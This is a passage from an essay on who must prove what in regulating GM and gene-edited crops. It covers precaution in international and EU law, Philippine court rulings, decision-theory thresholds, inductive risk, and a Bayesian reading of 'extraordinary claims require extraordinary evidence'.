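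Regulators have traditionally had to produce evidence of harm before restricting a new product, a presumption that, as Holdway notes, favours the product. Some advocates hold that the precautionary principle automatically reverses this burden. Argentina argued something close to that before the International Court of Justice, where it wanted Uruguay to prove that a pulp mill it had authorised on the river between the two countries would not cause significant damage. In 2010 the court held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the countries' river treaty but did not therefore reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove pollution and failed, although the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult.

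Delaying a decision on a product can have the same effect as refusing it. From October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops without formally refusing them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay". The panel declined to say whether precaution had become a general principle of international law. Under WTO rules, a government may restrict a product provisionally while the science is insufficient, but it must then look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

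The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues for sharing the burden of proof in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007), and also stresses the incentive to produce information. Whoever loses when evidence is missing has a reason to look for it. If critics must prove harm, a company with a worrying early result has a reason not to run a second test, whereas a company that must show safety has a reason to run it. A workable division might ask Tomas for a credible path to harm, such as a nearby wild relative that crosses with wheat, and then ask the company to measure how often the crossing happens.

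The weakness of this incentive is that the party with the most reason to produce evidence also has the most reason to produce favourable evidence. European food law now partly guards against this by requiring companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority of the studies they commission, so that they can't quietly drop an unfavourable one. A heavy burden of proof is also harder for public institutes and small breeders to afford than for large seed companies. In ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), the former public health dean Nina Gloriani puts the safety assessment of a biotech crop at 10 to 14 years, while an official of the Philippine biosafety committee puts the government's review of an application at 35 to 40 working days. On those figures, nearly all of the time is spent preparing the application.

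### How strong the evidence has to be

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard. Suppose that acting on a claim gains B if the claim is true and costs C if it is false, both compared with not acting. If the claim has probability p, the average result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

Acting beats not acting when this is above zero. Collecting the terms with p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the rule is to act when

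p > C / (B + C).

If acting on a true claim would bring a benefit of 10 and acting on a false one would do harm of 90, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. With the amounts reversed, it is 0.1. The same formula, with a benefit of 7 and a harm of 5, gives the 42 percent chance at which adding iron to Hansson's dying lake became worthwhile. It also loosely fits criminal courts. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

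The claim in the formula can be a promise or a warning. If the claim is that an insecticide harms children, and acting on it means an inexpensive restriction, then B is large, C is small, and fairly weak evidence is enough, which is the reasoning behind the Rio wording. If the claim is that a new wheat will make irrigation unnecessary, and acting on it means cancelling the irrigation scheme, then C is a lost harvest and the evidence has to be very strong.

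One person can therefore hold one belief and apply different standards of proof to different decisions. Anna, the farmer, gives the wheat a one in ten chance of working. Planting it in a single field might cost her 1 in seed and effort and gain her 15 if it works, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 1/16, about 6 percent. She plants it. Cancelling the irrigation scheme might save the ministry 20 if the wheat works or lose it 180 if it fails, so cancelling makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. Anna is right to be appalled at the idea of cancelling the scheme on a one in ten chance.

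Demanding zero risk means setting the threshold at 1, which, under the formula, is justified only if the benefit is worth nothing or the possible loss is unlimited. Some critics argue that GM crops threaten an unlimited loss, and they need to support that claim. Critics who demand zero risk without making that claim are treating the benefit as worthless, even if they don't mean to.

All of this assumes that people agree on B and C and that both fall on the same people. A seed company collects much of the gain from a new crop, while a neighbour may get the weed. The formula also assumes a final choice between acting and not acting, though a small trial is often possible, and it judges options by their average result. Under the cautious rule from Buchak's career example, which squares the chance of success, the threshold becomes the square root of the ordinary one, so 0.9 rises to about 0.95.

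### Inductive risk, and counting one doubt twice

Scientists may also be making value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People want much more confidence in the claim about the drug. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

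Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. The probability that a vaccine is free of live virus is the same whether it is given to children or animals, but the two uses call for different thresholds. This division of labour is attractive, and the formula above relies on it.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines studies of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver on different occasions counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Before anyone calculates a probability, someone has to decide how to classify those slides, and calling them all tumours raises more false alarms while calling none of them tumours misses more real ones.

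Statistical conventions similarly put the burden of proof on those who claim harm. Researchers commonly report a difference only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time, which limits false positives. If a new food doubled the rate of some tumour in rats from 10 to 20 percent, a trial with 50 rats on the new food and 50 on the old would fail to detect the increase about seven times in ten. "No significant difference" from such a trial is therefore weak evidence of safety, although it sounds like a finding of safety.

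According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen John argues that ordinary science and science done for regulators should use different standards. Ordinary science looks for truth and can wait, while science done for regulators should above all help to avoid harm. This is sensible as long as everyone knows which standard a given result had to meet.

Lowering a probability estimate out of caution counts the same doubt twice if the threshold for approval already reflects how bad a mistake would be. Suppose approving a crop would gain 30 if it is safe and lose 70 if it isn't, so the threshold is 70 percent. The evidence makes safety 80 percent likely, so the crop should pass. But an official who worries about a mistake lowers the 80 to 65, and the crop fails. The official has treated the loss from a mistake as about 150 instead of 70, without telling anyone and perhaps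 without noticing.

The way regulators divide their work makes it easy to count caution twice. In its 2000 communication, as van den Belt describes it, the European Commission left room for a safety margin in the scientific assessment of a risk and then assigned the precautionary principle to the politicians who act on that assessment. A pathologist who leans towards caution on borderline slides may add another layer. Each step is defensible, but the total can be far more cautious than anyone would have chosen openly. Doubt about benefits can be counted twice too. Anna's estimate of one in ten already reflects the poor record of earlier drought-proof seeds, so if she also raised her threshold because such seeds usually disappoint, she would count the same failures against the new wheat twice. Her threshold should reflect how bad a mistake would be, not how often earlier seeds failed.

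### Drugs, seeds and crops

Countries ask for evidence of benefit in some fields and hardly at all in others. Since 1962, American law has required a drug company to supply substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug has the effect the company claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed drugs it had previously let onto the market on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had reached decisions on more than 3,000 products and found about a third of them ineffective.

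Drugs justify the higher demand for evidence. Most carry some risk, so a useless one does net harm. Patients often recover without treatment, so they can't tell from their own case whether a pill worked. Someone taking an ineffective drug may also be going without an effective one. A farmer can judge a seed somewhat better, because she can plant two kinds side by side, but she would still need several dry years to learn much about drought tolerance.

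Regulation of GM crops mostly concerns safety. In the European Union, a company must show that its crop does not harm health or the environment, and that food from the crop does not mislead consumers and is not nutritionally worse than the food it replaces. The company does not have to show that the crop yields more. Politicians may take other legitimate factors into account, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or economic effects. More than half of them did so that year.

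In the United States, the Department of Agriculture assesses whether a GM plant could become a pest. Since 1992 the FDA has invited companies to consult it about food safety, and they do so voluntarily. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates the insecticidal proteins in Bt crops as pesticides and weighs their economic, social and environmental benefits against their risks. American regulators therefore consider benefits for insect resistance, one of the two main GM traits, though pesticide law lets them waive proof that a product works and leave buyers to judge whether it does.

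Europe's ordinary seed law does require something like proof of benefit. Before a company may sell a new variety of wheat or maize, official trials must show that the variety has value for cultivation and use, which in practice means that it improves on existing varieties in some respect. The rule applies to both GM and conventional varieties. Anna's wheat would have to pass these trials, although two seasons of them might not include a drought.

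Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 goes further. In addition to safety, the authorities must give considerable weight to whether releasing a genetically modified organism will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Supporters can point out that a society has little reason to accept even a small risk if it gains nothing in return. A company can object that officials are poor judges of what will turn out useful, and that the law doesn't say how much benefit is enough. The test need not be strict. Norwegian authorities have let florists import genetically modified purple carnations, although their benefit to society can't be large.

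| Rule | Who supplies evidence | What it must show | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drug law | The company | Safety, and benefit in controlled studies | No sale |
| American food law for GM crops | The company, by voluntary consultation | Safety | Sale is legal, at the company's risk |
| EU law on GM crops | The company | Safety for health and the environment | No sale or planting |
| EU seed law | The company, through official trials | Value compared with existing varieties | No sale of the seed |
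| Norway's gene technology law | The company | Safety, plus benefit to society and sustainability | No release |

### Substantial equivalence

Toxicologists can test an additive by feeding rats a hundred times the normal human dose, but assessors can't do this with a whole food such as maize because rats can't eat that much. In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommended comparison instead. The company compares the new crop's nutrients, natural toxins, allergens and growth with those of a familiar counterpart. If the two are substantially equivalent apart from the added trait, assessors treat the new food as safe as the old one and concentrate their tests on the difference.

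In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, this is a presumption that a new food similar in composition to a traditional one should be treated as safe until there is reason to think otherwise. It rests on people's long experience of eating the traditional food, whose safety many of them take on trust, since few traditional foods ever went through a safety trial.

In *Beyond 'substantial equivalence'*, published in *Nature* in 1999, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer called substantial equivalence a pseudo-scientific concept, a commercial and political judgement presented as a scientific one. They objected, correctly, that nobody had defined how different a GM food could be before it no longer counted as equivalent. They also argued that the concept gave companies an excuse not to run biological and toxicological tests. Defenders replied that the comparison was the starting point of an assessment.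 European legislators adopted that view in 2003, when they stopped letting companies sell substantially equivalent GM foods after simply notifying the authorities. They reasoned that showing equivalence is a key step in a safety assessment but is not a safety assessment in itself.

European assessors also now require companies to run two statistical tests, one of whether the GM plant differs from its parent and one of whether it falls within the range of ordinary commercial varieties. A small or careless trial counts against the company in the second test, because the data may be too weak to prove equivalence. This removes much of the advantage that weak trials used to give companies.

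### Gene editing in European law

Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have caused random mutations with radiation and chemicals and kept the useful ones. The EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms exempted plants bred in this way. When gene editing arrived, the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups argued that the exemption shouldn't cover it. An adviser to the Court of Justice disagreed in January 2018, but in July the judges sided with the union. They held that the legislators had meant to exempt only methods with a long safety record, and that newer methods might carry risks like those of moving genes between species. They thought excluding edited plants from the directive would defeat its precautionary purpose.

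The ruling rests on a reasonable presumption based on experience, but its results were odd. A plant with one known edit needed a full GM assessment, while a plant with thousands of unknown mutations from radiation needed none. Legislators could have removed the inconsistency by regulating both, as some critics of radiation breeding would have liked, but they chose to relax the rules for editing.

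The European Commission proposed this in 2023. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). On 21 April 2026 the Council, which represents the governments, adopted the text with 18 of 27 states in favour. According to Inf'OGM, those states represented 66.59 percent of the EU's population, just above the required 65. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against. The European Commission reports that Parliament approved the Council's text unchanged on 17 June and that the law came into force on 16 July. As of December 2026 it doesn't yet govern any plant, because its main rules apply only from July 2028. Officials are still drafting the detailed requirements for applicants.

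The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) contains the text that became law. It leaves the burden of proof on the breeder but changes what the breeder must show. To reach category 1, which is exempt from the GM rules, a plant must meet numerical limits. A targeted edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, but may delete any number. Each protein-coding stretch of DNA may carry at most three such edits. The plant may carry at most 20 modifications for each set of chromosomes, so maize, with two sets, could have 40, and bread wheat, with six, could have 120.

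Under the OECD's substantial equivalence, assessors measured what was in the food, whereas officials applying the new law count changes to the DNA. The legislators reason that nature and ordinary breeding produce changes of the same kind and size, so the risks are comparable. The count is a clear standard that anyone can check, and van den Belt's opponents in the French dispute never offered one. But it measures how different the DNA is, and a single changed letter can greatly alter a plant's behaviour. Some weedkiller tolerance comes from such a change, and would have counted as equivalent if the legislators had not excluded tolerance by name.

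Drought tolerance isn't on the list of exclusions. Suppose the hypothetical wheat carries an intact desert-grass gene, inserted at a chosen place without disrupting any other gene. If breeders could have crossed wheat with the desert grass, the plant can enter category 1, and nobody has to assess whether the gene will turn the grass along Tomas's field margins into a weed. He would have to rely on general laws about nature conservation and environmental liability. If the desert grass is too distantly related to cross with wheat, the same gene with the same effect needs a full GM assessment. This distinction seems poorly suited to his worry, though it may suit most others well enough.

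Promised benefits matter at three points in the new law. A breeder seeking category 1 status must supply scientific evidence that the edit is connected with the intended trait, which is weaker than showing that farmers gain from it. Category 2 plants, which stay under the GM rules, get a faster risk assessment and extra advice if they have a trait with the "potential to contribute" to sustainable farming. The Commission and member states must also monitor the environmental, economic and social effects of the new traits, good and bad, with a first report due three to seven years after the first decision. A promised benefit can therefore speed up a plant's assessment, while its actual effects are measured later. This is defensible when the assessment stays as strict, since a false promise then does little more than move a plant up the queue.

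GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* lists two cases published in September 2026, one by the Slovak government before the Court of Justice and one by the organic breeding association Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others before the General Court. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) welcomed the Slovak case and said that the law violates the precautionary principle and people's freedom of choice. The challengers now bear the burden of proof, because EU judges presume that a law is valid until they annul it. The judges also usually allow legislators wide discretion over complex science. The 2018 ruling helps Slovakia less than it might seem to, because the judges were interpreting a directive that legislators have since changed.

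### The Philippine rulings

Philippine judges have gone furthest in using precaution to decide who must prove what. The Supreme Court's 2010 rules for environmental cases require a judge who lacks full scientific certainty about a causal link to apply the precautionary principle and give the constitutional right to a healthy environment "the benefit of the doubt".

In 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, sued to stop field trials of Bt eggplant, which makes its own insecticide. The Philippine Supreme Court ruled for them in December 2015. The judges found that uncertainty, possible serious harm and possible irreversible harm were all present, ended the trials permanently, and struck down the government's GM regulations. In July 2016 they set their own decision aside because the trials had finished and the permits had expired before the ruling, leaving nothing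 to stop. By then the government had also written new regulations. The reversal did not settle whether the judges had been right about the eggplant's dangers.

In 2021 the Philippines approved commercial planting of Golden Rice, which produces a nutrient the body turns into vitamin A, and in 2022 it approved Bt eggplant. MASIPAG and others petitioned again, and the government defended the permits on the grounds that officials had followed the prescribed procedure. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits and ordered a halt. According to GMWatch's *All commercial propagation of golden rice and Bt eggplant must be stopped*, the halt was to last until the agencies "submit proof of safety" and of compliance with the law. The court also froze other GM applications. In August it limited the order to the two crops but kept the halt because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about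 their effects, the Inquirer reported.

The phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, under which a government may not use a lack of full certainty as an excuse for delaying protection. The judges in Manila instead treated that lack as sufficient reason to stop a crop. Since full certainty is never available, their order specified who had to supply evidence but not what level of evidence would satisfy the court. They could have avoided this by listing the missing studies that mattered to their decision. Part of the ruling concerned weak procedures for assessing risk, which agencies can repair, and that part is much easier to defend.

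The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which developed the rice locally, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decisions. Manila Bulletin (2025), citing a US Department of Agriculture report of 1 December, said the court was still reviewing the case. Outside the courtroom, ISAAA, which promotes GM crops and was itself a party to the eggplant case, has run seminars for members of the judiciary with companies and an industry association. A 2025 workshop it held with Bayer's seed business ended in a call for a "risk-based" application of the precautionary principle.

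In April 2026, regulators approved the planting of another GM rice, with added iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports the MASIPAG network's objection that officials had used the same 2021 regulations the courts had faulted. MASIPAG wants the planting suspended and the safety documents published. Publishing them would take regulators little effort and would let critics say which evidence they find missing.

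## What makes a claim extraordinary

A ministry can use the threshold formula to work out how probable a promised benefit has to be before it is worth acting on. The ministry still has to judge how probable the benefit is, and the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is a rule for that judgement. People often quote the maxim without explaining which claims count as extraordinary or how much evidence would be enough.

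### From miracles to flying saucers

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence grew out of arguments about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He weighed evidence by counting observations. A hundred on one side and fifty on the other leave people in doubt, while a hundred against one make them fairly sure. When a witness reports something unusual, our experience that witnesses mostly tell the truth conflicts with our experience that such things seldom happen. The report becomes weaker evidence as the event becomes more unusual. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and concluded that testimony could establish one only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

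Hume also described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. The prince was wrong, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled frost and so he needed very strong testimony to believe in it.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs". He explained that people sort possible events into classes and call an event extraordinary when its class has very few members. A hundred heads in a row is extraordinary because so few sequences are that orderly. Drawing the number 475,813 from a million numbers is ordinary, even though it is as unlikely as any other draw, because nobody has put that number in a class of its own.

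Later writers turned the idea into a slogan, which both doubters and believers used. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes a critic of the Quakers who wrote in 1824 that extraordinary claims "can rest only on extraordinary proofs". A 1911 book defending spirit photography contains the sentence "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence" and then presents evidence for its own claims.

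The modern wording comes from two Americans, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review*, Truzzi wrote "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." He explained that a witness who saw two men shaking hands needs less support than one who saw two men floating in the air. He repeated the sentence in the singular in *On the Extraordinary* (1978). Sagan's version was "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." ADS-L's *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post on a mailing list about American English, traces his earliest known use of it to *The Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. He used it again in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979), where he was discussing levitation, alien spacecraft and the notion that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids.

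Sagan's wording is better because evidence comes in degrees and no empirical science can offer proof in the strict sense. But the geologist David Deming points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) that Sagan defined neither an extraordinary claim nor the evidence that would suffice for one.

### Laplace's urn

Probability theory can supply both definitions. It is easiest to see how with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a one in five chance has odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, then takes this form:

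posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* defines an extraordinary claim as one that is extremely improbable on background knowledge alone, and extraordinary evidence as evidence strong enough to offset that improbability. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the new evidence (the prior odds) by this ratio gives the odds after it (the posterior odds). If the prior odds are 1 to 999, the claim becomes more likely than not once the likelihood ratio passes 999.

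Laplace used an urn to show how this works with witnesses. In a version with rounder numbers, the urn holds 999,999 white balls and one black one. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who names the wrong colour once in 1,000 draws reports that it is black. In a million draws, each from the full urn, we would expect one black ball and about a thousand white ones that the witness calls black. So the report has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being true, even though the witness is right 99.9 percent of the time.

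Now suppose the balls carry numbers from one to a million, and an equally reliable witness reports 475,813. The prior odds are the same as for the black ball. But for the report to be false, the witness has to make a mistake and also pick this number out of 999,999 wrong ones. That almost never happens, so the report is about 99.9 percent likely to be true.

| | Witness reports "black" | Witness reports "475,813" |
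|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 999,999 |
| Chance of this report if it is true | 999 in 1,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Chance of this report if it is false | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a billion |
| Likelihood ratio | 999 | About a billion |
| Posterior odds | About 1 to 1,000 | 999 to 1 |

The numbered urn example answers the Welsh minister Richard Price's objection to Hume that people believe lottery results on ordinary testimony. As Earman (1993) recounts in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, Price observed that readers believe a newspaper's report that ticket 11,423 has won however many tickets there were. He was right. Extra tickets make each result less probable, but they also make a mistaken report less likely to name that particular ticket, and the two effects cancel. But Price was wrong to conclude that improbability as such never weakens a report, as the black ball example shows.

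Hume's own rule also fails in the numbered urn case, at least if one compares the chance that the witness errs with the chance of the event. The witness is far more likely to make a mistake (one in 1,000) than 475,813 is to be drawn (one in a million), so Hume would have to reject a report that is almost certainly true. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, traces the fault to Hume's assumption that a given kind of testimony is equally likely to be false whatever it reports. The assumption works for a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has a rare genetic condition. It fails when a witness could be wrong in many ways, because the relevant chance is that of this particular false report.

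Laplace also considered a witness with something to gain in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In his example, a witness who lies one time in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers, and the report is 90 percent credible. Laplace calculated that its credibility falls to 7.5 percent if the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine. The same reasoning applies to a company that reports a large gain from its own seed. Its mistakes are more likely to favor the seed, because it checks a disappointing figure more carefully than a flattering one.

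A recent version of the lottery objection is less convincing than Price's. In *Belief in Miracles and the Presumed Requirement of Extraordinary Evidence*, Larmer (2024) imagines that his son, who never buys lottery tickets, phones to say he found one in the street and a shop confirmed it won the jackpot. Larmer thinks it would be irrational not to believe him, and concludes that modest evidence is enough for a rare event unless other evidence conflicts with it. But hardly anyone finds a winning ticket in the street, even though some ticket usually wins the lottery. Suppose this happens to one son in 100 million each year, and one in a million makes such a call as a joke or by mistake. The story then has about a 1 percent chance of being true. If only one in a billion made a false call, the chance would be 91 percent. Larmer's confidence in his son therefore depends on how rare he believes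 such false calls are, and he could check the story by asking to see the ticket.

Several improbable stories from one person are harder to believe than one. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, the philosopher Lydia McGrew discusses Henry, who tells one tale after another about meeting celebrities. She argues that he loses credibility because he tells so many separate stories, much as someone who claimed to have won the lottery several times would. Claims that a seed offers higher yields, drought tolerance and no need for fertiliser, each through a different gene, are harder to believe together for the same reason. If each claim has a one in ten chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand.

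### Three meanings, three claims

People can use Bayes' rule to update a low prior probability, but they must first decide which claims should have one. They use "extraordinary" in at least three ways.

Deming's definition is the narrowest. On his reading of Hume, a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one observations to establish that lead can float unsupported. Extraordinary evidence is therefore just a very large amount of ordinary evidence. The claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly was never extraordinary by this definition, because the stones people had seen falling had no engines or wings.

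Laplace's idea of small classes suggests a wider meaning, in which a claim is extraordinary if similar claims rarely turn out to be true, that is, if their base rate is low.

In everyday use, though, people often call a claim extraordinary only because it surprises them. Truzzi warned against this. He thought most people find a lake monster stranger than telepathy, although an undiscovered animal would upset zoology much less than telepathy would upset psychology. McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, gives an example of a claim that is surprising but not improbable: every minute, you inhale a few of the molecules that Julius Caesar breathed out as he died. A calculation is enough to show this. One breath contains about as many molecules as there are breaths in the whole atmosphere, so once the air has mixed, each breath holds about one of Caesar's.

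Continental drift is a hard case for all three meanings. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Most geologists were astonished, and many rejected the idea for half a century. By Deming's test the claim was not extraordinary, because nobody had measured the continents precisely enough to show that they stood still. There were too few similar claims for their record to be much help.

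Critics had one strong argument, that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. This counted heavily against his explanation but less against the movement itself, since he could cite matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. A fair prior probability for continental drift would have been low but not tiny.

In the 1960s, ships towing magnetometers found stripes of magnetised rock running in mirror image on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. New sea floor spreading outwards from a ridge would produce that pattern, and hardly anything else would, so the likelihood ratio in favour of spreading was enormous, even though the instruments were ordinary. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years.

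Cold fusion shows the flaw in Deming's definition. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode was producing more heat than chemistry could explain, which they attributed to nuclear fusion at room temperature. Deming denies that such a claim is extraordinary merely because nobody has achieved the result before. He would count earlier failures against it only if the apparatus and circumstances had been identical. If even one detail differs, he says, the score is "one-to-zero in favor".

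Almost nothing is extraordinary by that standard, not even a perpetual motion machine, if it has a new kind of flywheel. Hume, however, thought the Indian prince was right to demand very strong testimony about frost, even though frost did not contradict anything the prince had seen. Decades of nuclear physics did apply to Fleischmann and Pons's jar, since known fusion reactions producing that much heat should also have released dangerous amounts of radiation. Small amounts of surplus heat are easy to mismeasure, so the evidence also had a low likelihood ratio. Other laboratories soon looked for the heat and the radiation, and most found neither. Supporters often replied by pointing to differences in the palladium, which is the kind of reply Deming's rule allows.

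Surprise was a poor guide here too. The announcement shocked physicists far more than it shocked newspaper readers, who had no reason to know how much it contradicted.

The claim that a new crop yields 30 percent more is ordinary by Deming's test, because no mass of observations contradicts it and no law of nature forbids it. The record of similar claims may make it surprising or not, depending on what the crop is compared with. In a field where caterpillars would otherwise eat a third of the harvest, a crop that kills caterpillars could easily yield 30 percent more than an unprotected one. A 30 percent gain over what farmers already grow and spray, averaged over many places and years, would be far more surprising. Yields of the main cereals have typically risen by around 1 percent a year, so the gain would be a quarter of a century's progress at once. A plant breeder would be startled by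 it, though a city reader used to yearly improvements in phones might find it modest.

Suppose that one in 50 seeds sold with such a promise delivered, making the prior odds 1 to 49. A field trial would show the gain 80 percent of the time if the promise were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. A successful trial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability from 2 percent to about 25 percent. A second success raises it to 84 percent and a third to about 99 percent. Extraordinary evidence can therefore consist of three ordinary trials, provided they are independent. If the company ran all three at the same well-watered research station, the later trials would partly repeat the mistakes of the first. Laplace set the same condition for two witnesses who name the same ball, whose agreement is strong evidence only if they have not colluded.

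The most useful definition calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is very low, either because there is strong evidence against it or because similar claims have a long record of failure. Fleischmann and Pons's cold fusion claim was extraordinary mainly for the first reason, and the claim of a general 30 percent gain would be extraordinary for the second.

### Subjectivity, orthodoxy and ordinary claims

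Critics object that judging a claim extraordinary is subjective. Deming argues that nobody can base scientific method on an aphorism whose meaning depends on the person using it. Prior probabilities do vary from person to person. Secular Frontier accepts this and suggests that people who disagree should state the background knowledge they are relying on.

Bayes' rule also makes disagreements about priors matter less, because people who start from different priors can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is. Anna, the farmer, gave the drought-proof wheat a 10 percent chance, and the company's preferred count of past seeds implied 50 percent. After one successful trial with a likelihood ratio of 16, Anna's estimate would be 64 percent and the company's 94. After a second, they would be 97 and more than 99 percent, and the disagreement would hardly matter. This works only if both trust the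 trials. If Anna suspects that the company chose the best fields, she will give its results a lower likelihood ratio, and more results of the same kind won't bring their estimates together.

A more serious complaint is that the maxim protects established opinion. Deming gives the example of geologists who proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. They had found glass spherules, iridium and traces of wildfire in layers of that age. Two critics called the claim extraordinary and warned that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up science's credibility. Deming is right that calling a claim extraordinary doesn't show whether it is true. It would be more useful to ask how often such layers form without an impact, because the less often they do, the stronger the evidence is.

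The maxim, properly used, leaves room for new ideas, since a low prior probability is not zero. Hume and Laplace were both careless about this. Laplace wrote that some things are "so extraordinary that nothing can balance their improbability", which would mean that no evidence could change anyone's mind about them. Earman replies that physicists spend a great deal of money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen, and that this would make no sense if they gave it no chance. Sagan himself wrote that scientists should pursue the extraordinary.

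The complaint is still partly right in practice. Truzzi allowed scientists to give an unlikely report low priority, but if everyone does so, nobody collects the evidence that might confirm it. Wegener's supporters had to wait for ships to survey the ocean floor, largely for other reasons.

The opposite danger is that ordinary claims receive too little scrutiny. Truzzi admitted that poor work and even fraud pass more easily when a result is expected, though he thought later research would correct most of it. Deming is less confident, and cites a large attempt to repeat published psychology experiments in which only 47 percent of the original effects fell within the range that the repetitions supported. Laplace gave an older example from 1656, when physicians attested that the diseased eye of a niece of the philosopher Blaise Pascal had healed after she touched a relic. Pascal and the playwright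 Racine accepted this as a miracle. Miracles did not seem improbable in their time, so the claim struck them as fairly ordinary.

Estimating a claim's prior probability is more reliable than judging the claim by how it sounds. A promise of 3 percent more grain sounds modest and attracts little scrutiny, but if most such promises fail, it needs good evidence too. Under Bayes' rule, a weak trial is still weak evidence when its result is unsurprising.

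### Benefits, harms and permission

The same arithmetic applies to claims of harm. Suppose someone reports that a new wheat poisons everyone who eats it within a week, but thousands of people have eaten it for a year without falling ill. That claim is extraordinary, and a single anonymous letter is too little evidence to believe it. Crops often cross with close wild relatives nearby, so Tomas, the botanist, makes a more ordinary claim when he predicts that the wheat will do so. His further claim that the offspring will become a serious weed has a lower prior probability and needs more support. Supporters and opponents of GM crops accuse each other of making extraordinary claims, and either side can be right about a particular claim.

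Even a well-founded probability isn't enough to decide what to permit. If the black ball in the urn is a bomb, the witness's report that someone has drawn it still has only a 0.1 percent chance of being true, but anyone in the room would be wise to leave. They would leave because of the harm a mistake could cause, as in the threshold formula, without believing the report.

Sagan wrote that the burden of proof should fall squarely on those who make the proposals, but he was discussing which ideas deserve acceptance, not how a ministry should decide which seeds a company may sell.

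## Why large benefits reported early tend to shrink

A long record of similar failures can make a promise extraordinary. Plant scientists have such a record for the promise that changing one or a few genes will make a crop yield much more.

In August 2022, news outlets reported that three added genes had raised soybean yields by up to a third. Merritt Khaipho-Burch, a doctoral student in plant breeding at Cornell University, replied on Twitter that she would need many more and much better field trials before she believed it. Williams recalls in *Time to fight the over-hype* that the tweet started lively discussions about how to measure yield. A year later, Khaipho-Burch and twelve other scientists published a commentary in *Nature*.

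*Scale up trials to validate modified crops' benefits* (Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that over two decades journals had published yield gains of 10 to 68 percent from modifying one or a few genes in rice, maize, tobacco and soybean. Breeders consider a gain of 1 to 5 percent in a single generation, measured over several years and many places, a true breakthrough. Hardly any of the published gains had led to higher yields on farms. The thirteen researchers do not oppose the technology, and the online title of their commentary begins "Genetic modification can improve crop yields". But many of them are breeders and quantitative geneticists, and the comparison favours their own methods.

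### One gene in 1,671

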